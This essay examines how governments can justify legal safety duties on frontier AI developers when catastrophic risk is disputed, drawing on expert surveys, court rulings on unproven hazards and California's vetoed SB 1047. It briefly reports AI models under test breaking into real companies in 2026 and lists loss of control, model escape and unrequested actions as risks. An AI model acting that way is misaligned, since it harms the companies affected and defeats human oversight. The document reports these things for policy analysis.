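# Justifying mandatory safety duties on AI developers when the risk is disputed

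## What the duties are and what is disputed

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power they use in training. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have begun to place legal safety duties on these companies, ranging from publishing a safety plan to submitting to outside audits. Some proposals would also let an official block a model's release. Legislators are mostly concerned with rare but very large harms, such as a biological attack that a model helped to plan, a cyberattack on essential services, or a model that its operators can no longer control. US frontier AI laws and bills call this catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident, although their numerical thresholds differ.

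Catastrophic AI harm is a disputed risk because informed people disagree about the danger and no agreed data exist to settle the matter. Legislatures still have to decide whether to compel these companies, and a vote to wait leaves the public exposed to whatever risk there is. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI catastrophe, predicts that superintelligent AI would go "catastrophically wrong" if people built it with current methods. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralized control of AI as the biggest danger.

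### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

The duties range from ones that barely limit a company's freedom to build and release what it likes to ones that take the release decision away from it. The table arranges six of them by how restrictive they are. Most of the examples come from an overview of US law by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The exception is licensing, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities, discusses as an option.

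| Duty | What the developer must do | A US example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Write a safety plan and make it public | California, since January 2026 |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority, within a set time, about specified harms, breaches or losses of control | California, since January 2026 |
| Pre-deployment testing | Test a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release | Bills in Congress; voluntary federal cybersecurity evaluations |
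| Independent audit | Let an outside body check whether the company follows its plan, or whether the plan is adequate | Illinois, annually from 2028 |
| Approval before release | Obtain a license or other permission for each model | The licensing option in Anderljung and colleagues |
| Suspension | Withdraw or halt a model when an authority orders it | Bills in Congress |

Duties to publish and report leave every decision about a model with the company, though they take staff time and reveal some information the company would otherwise keep secret. Connecticut has legislated for less than that, requiring internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. A testing duty adds delay, and an audit brings in someone whose judgment the company does not control. Requiring approval is a bigger change because the company can no longer release a model unless an official approves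 it.

Suspension comes last because it is the harshest measure for a given model. Across the industry, it may be less restrictive than approval, since a government could hold the power for years without using it, while a licensing rule would affect every release. The order can also change with the details of a rule. For example, a testing rule with a six-month queue restricts more than a quick and predictable license. Suspension is an emergency power that lets the government stop a particular model or activity when officials find a stated danger. The other five are standing duties, which bind every developer above the coverage threshold at all times. That threshold is the amount of computing power, revenue or spending at which the law starts to apply.

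### Four disagreements that look like one

People who say they disagree about "the risk" may disagree about whether the harm is possible, how probable it is, how bad it would be, or whether the proposed duty would reduce it. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent can still oppose an audit law because they expect auditors to catch nothing. A publishing duty can cost so little that even someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent supports it.

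Disagreement about whether a catastrophe is possible is usually narrower than it sounds. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety specialist, objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian account of a WIRED article. She also warns that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, so she accepts that a catastrophe could happen but doubts one route to it. The intrusions of 2026, in which models under test broke into real companies, settled part of this dispute by showing that a limited loss of control is possible. A takeover remains conjectural, as LeCun thinks.

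There are many estimates of the probability. The best-known attempt to make the camps confront each other, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters," generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2100 at 2.13 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, "neither side materially moved the other's views." They suspect that people looked for confirming evidence when the facts were unlikely to embarrass them soon. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave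 extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short, and overestimated how worried others were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. A legislature therefore can't settle the dispute by deferring to the group with the better record. Even if one group had done better, a good record over three years would be weak evidence about the accuracy of its forecasts for 2100.

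Newer surveys are larger but no more decisive. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a severe and permanent loss of human power at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean at 18.3 percent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. Scher, on TVW, overstated the median by describing it as a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all," since the question also covered outcomes short of extinction. Only about one in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented because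 those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and in answer to an open question 3 percent gave existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. The researcher who coded most of the answers by hand writes in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the concerns were more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. These findings are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a person can give a disaster a 10 percent chance and still worry more about what is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

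Smaller polls mostly show how widely opinion varies. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known for any estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, seems to hold two of these positions at once. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A central argument over SB 1047, the California bill that the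 governor vetoed in 2024, was whether estimates of this quality can guide policy.

Part of the spread comes from the dispute over severity. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers dangers from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control, and few surveys had compared such dangers one by one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did so in a Delphi study, which puts the same questions to experts in anonymous rounds and shows them one another's reasons between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming nobody adds new precautions. The average estimate was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24. The highest, 21.5 percent, was for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, weapons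 development and a model's ability to spread itself.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent. Expert opinion may have shifted in three years, but the two groups were also estimating different events. A catastrophe required about 800 million deaths in the tournament, whereas the Delphi study required one million deaths, $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or equivalent damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies, and acknowledge that biases may inflate them.

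Legislatures most need to know whether a duty would help, but that question gets the least attention. The Delphi panel made a second set of estimates on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts." The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent, and the chance from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 percent. No risk fell below 5 percent. These estimates offer only limited support for regulation, because the study did not define the efforts and its experts may have pictured quite different policies. The experts also did not estimate the effect of specific measures such as audits or incident reports. Worry about AI does not imply agreement on a remedy, either. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent wanted more safety research, but 34 percent preferred faster development, 34 percent slower and 29 percent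 the current speed.

### Two grounds for compulsion

How much these disagreements matter depends on how a government justifies the duties. An order to evacuate a town in the path of a wildfire rests on the present-threat ground, that a specific danger exists now or is about to arise. The order is unjustified if there is no fire, and it should lapse once the fire has passed. A fire code rests on the public-interest ground, that the duty serves safety, information or trust in general. Every hotel must install alarms and keep its exits clear, and inspectors do not have to show that a particular hotel is about to burn.

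Emergency powers are most naturally justified by a present threat, and standing duties by the public interest. Anderljung and colleagues made a public-interest argument in 2023. They wanted rules for models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, while acknowledging that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that severe. They argued for acting early because such capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so if regulators wait for proof of danger, a rule may come after the model is already in wide use.

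The weak point in the comparison is the evidence. After generations of building fires, officials know roughly how often hotels burn and how many lives an alarm saves, but for catastrophic AI harm they have only the surveys above. A defender of AI duties can answer that the lighter duties are partly meant to produce the missing knowledge, which is in the public interest even if the danger turns out to be small. That answer justifies incident reporting well but licensing rather poorly, because licensing takes much more from the developer than information.

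People also disagree about threats described as "present". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters split over how soon a government would restrict a model's release, and they interpreted Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model differently. Those who expected an early restriction took the decision as evidence that dangerous capability had arrived, while those who expected a later one thought the company's restraint made state action unnecessary.

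### Precaution and proportionality

The precautionary principle is a family of principles which hold that lack of proof of harm is not by itself a reason to leave a serious hazard unregulated. The weak form makes only this claim, and does not prescribe any particular measure. A well-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, bars governments from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so that whoever creates the hazard must show that it is acceptably safe before going ahead. Justifying a publishing duty requires only the weak form, while requiring approval before release comes close to the strong form.

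Critics of the strong form reply that delay also harms people if the delayed model would have sped up a treatment or helped defenders patch a flaw. Anderljung and colleagues favor regulation but warn against both overregulating and moving too slowly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad range, so they recommend limits with a margin of safety and would accept "good, not perfect" ones. The main question is then how wide the margin should be, which precaution alone can't determine.

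Proportionality is a test for that question. A measure passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a legitimate aim.
2. It helps to achieve that aim.
3. It restricts no more than necessary, so that no lighter measure would do as well.
4. It does not cost more than it is worth.

A law that requires a yearly audit to prevent mass casualties has a legitimate aim on almost anyone's view, provided that the harm is possible. Whether the audit helps depends on what auditors can detect, and this dispute about effect has been neglected. The company can argue that the audit is unnecessary because publishing its plan would achieve as much. Probability and severity matter most in the final weighing of costs against benefits. A legislature that believes the superforecasters may reach a different answer at that stage from one that believes the AI experts, though both may reach the same answer if the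 duty costs little. Courts faced similar problems long before AI, when they ruled on unproven hazards.

Three questions help to compare the laws, orders and bills that governments have produced since 2023: what justification the government gives, what evidence it or the developer must provide, and who bears the cost. The Delphi experts assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer who slows down alone becomes less competitive while everyone shares the benefit, which is an argument for binding all developers at once. TVW notes that some skeptics fear the resulting rules would favor the largest companies over smaller rivals.

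## How courts judged safety rules made before harm was proved

Governments have long imposed health and safety rules while experts still disagreed about a hazard or its remedy, and people subject to these rules have challenged them in court. In five of these cases, about a vaccine, a fuel additive, a solvent, an animal feed and a building material, courts set standards of proof that could be applied to AI duties. The standards differ in how much evidence a government needs, and only some of them apply to legislatures as well as agencies.

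### Choosing between expert opinions

In February 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's board of health ordered vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. State law let local boards do this when they thought it necessary for public health or safety, and an adult who refused had to pay five dollars. A resident named Jacobson refused. He offered to prove that vaccination often did lasting injury and occasionally killed, that no test could identify the people it would harm, and that he and his son had suffered badly from it. The trial court excluded all of this evidence as immaterial.

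In *Jacobson v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold Jacobson's conviction for refusing smallpox vaccination. Justice John Marshall Harlan acknowledged that some physicians thought vaccination useless or harmful. He wrote that the legislature had presumably known of the opposing views and had to choose between them, and that judges and juries had no role in remaking that choice. A court could overturn a health law only if the law had "no real or substantial relation" to health or safety, or if it plainly invaded constitutional rights.

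The test is generous to the government, but the court applied it to an easy case. According to a footnote in the ruling, only two of the 552 physicians whom the British Parliament questioned about vaccination in 1857 spoke against it. AI researchers are much more divided. In *Jacobson*, nobody denied that smallpox killed people or that it was in Cambridge, so the medical dispute was about the remedy. Harlan relied heavily on the presence of the disease, calling it "prevalent and increasing" and comparing the order to self-defense. The case therefore supports the present-threat ground most directly. An order to suspend a model after it has broken into a company's network resembles the Cambridge order more than a yearly audit does. Harlan added that even in an epidemic, courts could step in if officials used the power arbitrarily, for example by forcing vaccination on someone too ill to bear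 it.

In 2001 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos. Canada, a large exporter, had argued that people could use chrysotile, the most common type, safely under controls. The Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. France hardly needed to rely on one, because the evidence that chrysotile causes cancer was already strong. Still, on this reasoning a split among AI researchers would not by itself defeat a safety measure, since respected researchers such as Hinton and Bengio have warned of the risk. However, the ruling applies to trade disputes between states and gives an AI company no claim or defense.

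### What counts as danger

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 because it raised the octane rating. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare," and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years. Manufacturers of lead additives and refiners sued. They did not seriously dispute that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that the body can absorb it from the air, or that cars emitted about 90 percent of airborne lead. But the EPA could not prove how much harm the exhaust did. People also took in lead from food, and some children from peeling paint, and nobody could tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from. Researchers had no unexposed population to use as a control group, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. Nobody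 had yet lived a whole life at the emission levels of the time.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four. The companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual or probable harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes unharmed. He reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as danger, as can a large chance of a small harm. The risk needed to justify regulation is therefore "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided." Taken literally, this means that a harm ten times as bad needs only a tenth of the probability to justify regulation.

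If the possible harm from AI is human extinction, that formula would justify almost any rule at almost any probability above zero. Wright limited the formula by requiring the EPA to reason from evidence. The agency could draw conclusions from trends, preliminary data and projections based on imperfect data, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses." A rule based on an invented probability would fail this requirement, however large the possible harm.

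The D.C. Circuit also relied on a case in which weaker evidence led to a gentler remedy. Reserve Mining was discharging asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The theory that swallowing such fibers causes cancer was medically acceptable but unproved. Another appeals court found that the discharge endangered health, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote. The EPA had likewise phased lead down instead of banning it at once.

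Ethyl also argued that exhaust had to endanger health "in and of itself," without counting lead from food and paint. Wright compared this to asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone attempting suicide. The EPA could add up all the sources and then regulate the one that was easiest to reduce. A frontier developer makes a similar argument when it claims that its model adds little to what rival models and search engines already offer. Wright's answer only partly rebuts this claim, because lead from every source accumulates in the same bloodstream, whereas two models that give the same dangerous advice may be little worse than one.

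Four years later the US Supreme Court was less accommodating. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for benzene, an industrial solvent and fuel ingredient, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about exposures at or below 10. In the most suggestive study, Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected. The three had apparently breathed no more than 2 to 9 parts per million at Dow, though they had probably been exposed to other suspect chemicals elsewhere. OSHA did not claim this evidence was conclusive. It applied a general policy that no level of a carcinogen is safe until someone proves otherwise, so it set the lowest limit that industry could meet without being ruined.

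OSHA estimated that the rule would cost about $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in the first year of operation and $34 million a year after that, and would reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. An industry witness estimated that it would prevent at most two deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate, which put the recurring costs alone at roughly $100 million per death prevented.

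Five of the nine justices struck down the limit but disagreed about why. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but less than a majority of the Court. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before OSHA could set a standard, it had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" that a change in practice would reduce. It also had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not" to exist at the current limit.

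Under this standard, OSHA had to show that a worker's chance of getting cancer was probably significant, not that the worker would probably get cancer. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. These two risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left the range between them to the agency's judgment.

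OSHA also did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions and risk overprotecting workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. The EPA had found and explained a "significant risk" from lead, so its rule might have passed the same test. OSHA lost because it had not made such a finding and had required industry to prove safety, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. Congress can shift the burden of proof this way, as it has for new drugs, but the plurality saw no sign that it had done so here.

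Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent joined by three colleagues, argued that the plurality had invented the threshold, because the statute required OSHA to protect every worker as far as feasible on the best available evidence. He thought that when science cannot measure a risk, deciding whether to tolerate it is a question of policy, and that insisting on measurement makes workers bear the risk while it remains uncertain. His view gained some support in 1987, when OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. The delay probably did less harm than its length suggests, since many workplaces were already well below the old limit. If a harm could be both sudden and irreversible, waiting for better evidence might do far more damage.

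### Unproven but not hypothetical

European judges distinguished a disputed hazard from an imagined one most explicitly in a case about animal feed. In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, over concerns that bacteria would become resistant to it, spread to people and make related human medicines ineffective. According to Times Higher Education, nobody had proved a link between this use and resistance in humans when the Council acted, although the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending the practice immediately or gradually.

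Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. In 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance, now the EU's General Court, refused to suspend the ban during the case, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment program, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims in 2002, including that the Council had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle.

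The court required some scientific basis but not proof. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case in the *German Law Journal*, quotes the judgment as holding that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or of how serious its effects would be. However, a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk," meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. The measure against virginiamycin met this standard because scientists understood each step of the feared process reasonably well. Antibiotics favor resistant bacteria, and bacteria move between animals and people. Scientists lacked only proof that this process had produced resistance in humans.

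The judges also said that scientists assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and political institutions then decide how much risk the public should bear, though they may not insist on zero risk. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk in Denmark, the country that raised the alarm. The court let the Council depart from this conclusion because the Council had other scientific grounds.

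Between the ban and the judgment, the European Commission issued general guidance in its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. It said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat comparable situations alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and say who must produce the missing evidence. The Commission accepted that a company may have to prove safety where the law requires prior approval, but did not make this the general rule. The review condition matters most for duties with no end date, which otherwise continue even if the fear behind them turns out to be unfounded.

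### The standards in order of strictness

The table runs from the most lenient standard to the strictest.

| Case | What the government needs | Who had acted |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobson* | A real or substantial relation between the rule and public health or safety | A state legislature and a city board |
| WTO asbestos | Good-faith reliance on qualified and respected scientific opinion, which may be a minority view | A national government |
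| *Pfizer* | A scientific assessment that takes the risk beyond conjecture | The Council of the EU |
| *Ethyl* | A reasoned finding of significant risk, weighing probability against severity | A federal agency |
| Benzene | Substantial evidence that a significant risk more likely than not exists | A federal agency |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable, because courts applying different laws were answering somewhat different questions. The limits are clearer. The judges in *Ethyl* rejected the companies' demand for proof of actual harm, which would have been stricter than any standard in the table. The benzene plurality rejected the opposite extreme, which would let an agency regulate whatever industry cannot prove safe.

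### A hazard without dose or mortality data

Benzene researchers could measure exposure in parts per million and count deaths among exposed workers. OSHA said the data were too thin to show how deaths rose with the dose, but the Supreme Court plurality could reasonably ask it to attempt an estimate. No comparable data exist for catastrophic AI harm. A coverage threshold set in training compute is a rough marker of capability, and nobody knows how the risk of catastrophe changes with compute.

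If a court nevertheless asked for a significant risk in the benzene sense, the government's main numbers would be forecasts. Even the superforecasters' 2.13 percent chance of an event that kills over a tenth of humanity gives an average person a risk of death of at least two in a thousand, which is above the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant. The AI experts' figure gives at least twelve in a thousand. These estimates are large enough, but they might not count as substantial evidence because they record what people believe. The plurality allowed cautious assumptions for interpreting data, but there is very little data here.

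The lack of data is a reason to use the standard in *Ethyl*, with the *Pfizer* requirement as a minimum. Wright reasoned that regulators who wait for certainty can often act only after the harm, and that argument is stronger when one event could do most of the damage. For AI, regulators would be able to make a benzene-style finding mainly after a catastrophe.

On the opposing reading, missing data should count against the regulator. Lead and benzene were known poisons, and officials were extrapolating from large doses to small ones. With AI, they extrapolate from incidents such as the 2026 intrusions to a disaster on a scale that nobody has seen. A judge who sees it this way could treat an AI takeover as conjecture under *Pfizer*. The judge could also cite Stevens's warning that if an expert's opinion that some risk exists is enough, an agency can impose enormous costs for "little, if any,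 discernible benefit." Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the benzene opinion, wrote that OSHA had to find both that the risk was significant and that the new limit would significantly reduce it. For AI, there is even less evidence on whether a rule would reduce the risk than on whether the risk is significant.

This objection is strong against a rule based on a general probability of AI catastrophe, but weaker against one that names a particular route to harm. Testers can measure whether a model finds and exploits flaws in software, and models have already broken into real companies, so a severe cyberattack is much less hypothetical than an AI takeover. These tests don't show how often anyone would be hurt, but they give a court a chain of reasoning to examine.

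The evidence a rule needs also depends on the kind of duty it imposes. Even under the benzene plurality's strict approach, OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the permitted limit. Stevens called this a backstop that would let the agency check its assumptions and tighten the limit if it had set it too high. In a later dispute over cottonseed oil mills, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Labor Secretary found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower dust limits, but medical experts unanimously recommended health surveillance, partly to gather the evidence needed for an accurate assessment. Incident reporting and pre-deployment testing could provide similar evidence about AI risks.

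Some lawyers think precaution can require regulation as well as permit it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, although there is no scientific consensus on its probability. They base this on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. The judges in the five cases above didn't go that far. They asked whether a government was allowed to take action it had chosen to take, and none of them ordered a reluctant government to regulate.

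### Limits on agencies and limits on legislatures

*Ethyl* and the benzene case both concerned how much power Congress had given an agency. Neither held that Congress itself must prove a significant risk before it passes a law. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who agreed with striking down the benzene limit, called Congress "the ultimate regulator." In 1977, Congress endorsed the precautionary reading in *Ethyl* by rewriting the Clean Air Act's health provisions to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

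The same division of labor applies to costs. The plurality in the benzene case left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld cotton dust limits that OSHA had set without doing so, accepting that Congress had already weighed the two when it wrote the statute. In the United States, then, the legislature may carry out the last step of a proportionality test instead of a judge.

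How a court would judge a safety duty on AI developers depends largely on who writes it. If a state legislature requires developers to test models, a court would apply something like the lenient test in *Jacobson* to a developer's objection that the danger is unproven. If an agency imposes the same requirement under a vague statute, the developer can argue that lawmakers never authorized it. Recent rulings have strengthened that argument. In 2022 the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so an AI agency could not count on the "great deference" that the D.C. Circuit gave the EPA's reading of "will endanger."

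A legislature can also delegate too much power to an agency. Stevens suggested that a law letting OSHA regulate without any finding of significant risk might be an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the benzene limit because the statute gave the Labor Secretary too little guidance, according to the summary of his opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. A bill that let an official block any AI model posing an "unacceptable" risk, without defining that term, would invite the same objection.

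Legislatures also face legal limits, even when judges defer to them about science. A duty to publish a safety plan compels speech, which US courts examine under separate tests, and the Supreme Court noted in *Jacobson* that state law must yield where it conflicts with federal law. EU courts review both legislation and agency decisions for proportionality, so the duties in the EU AI Act are subject to that test too.

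## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

In late August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, asking for better evidence than US judges normally require of a legislature. A court reviewing the law would probably have deferred to the legislature's view of the science.

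### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million. The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm," which meant any of the following if a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

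- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
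- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill's definition of "critical harm" excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. This partly addressed the companies' argument that a model adds little to what a search engine offers.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown duty covered training and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people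 had downloaded.

Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The strictest provision would have prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means doing what a careful company would do in the circumstances, so a company can meet it even if harm follows. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risk. Earlier drafts were stricter, and TIME reported that much of the opposition was to a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurances" that a model posed no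 unreasonable risk. An opposing coalition complained in R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that an early version applied the precautionary principle by making developers guarantee against misuse. Such a guarantee would have been close to the strong form of the principle, which the final text avoided.

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a critical failure of controls.

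The attorney general could sue for damages, and for penalties if a violation caused injury, property loss or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped penalties for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release. The bill required publishing, reporting, testing and auditing, but not a license. The legislature justified these standing duties on the public-interest ground, finding that future AI "may also have the potential" to create novel threats, without claiming that any existing model was about to cause a disaster.

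### Newsom's two complaints

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

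The point about smaller models is a good one. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum was fixed apart from inflation, so the law would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The point about the setting of use is weaker. It suits harms such as a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical system, where the danger comes from what the software is used for. But a rule based on the setting would miss a person who seeks help with a pathogen from the same general chatbot that a student uses to write an essay, or a thief who steals a model's weights and can use them anywhere.

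Newsom's second complaint was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He wrote that even a California-only law had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He cited as better examples the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance, his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills he had just signed against "specific, known risks." According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he also announced that he was working on such an analysis with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, and others.

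Newsom's veto message did not specify what the analysis would have to show. If rising test scores for dangerous abilities were enough, he was asking for roughly what the D.C. Circuit accepted in the lead case, which let the EPA reason from trends and incomplete data. If he wanted a record of harm, no rule could come before the first disaster. He ruled out the second reading by writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow such protocols. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis.

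### Evidence of harm and evidence of capability

Members of Congress had complained about the lack of evidence before Newsom did. On August 7, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that no standardized tests yet existed that could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. Eight House Democrats from California then urged a veto. Lofgren said the bill had "very little public safety benefit," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune,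 2024).

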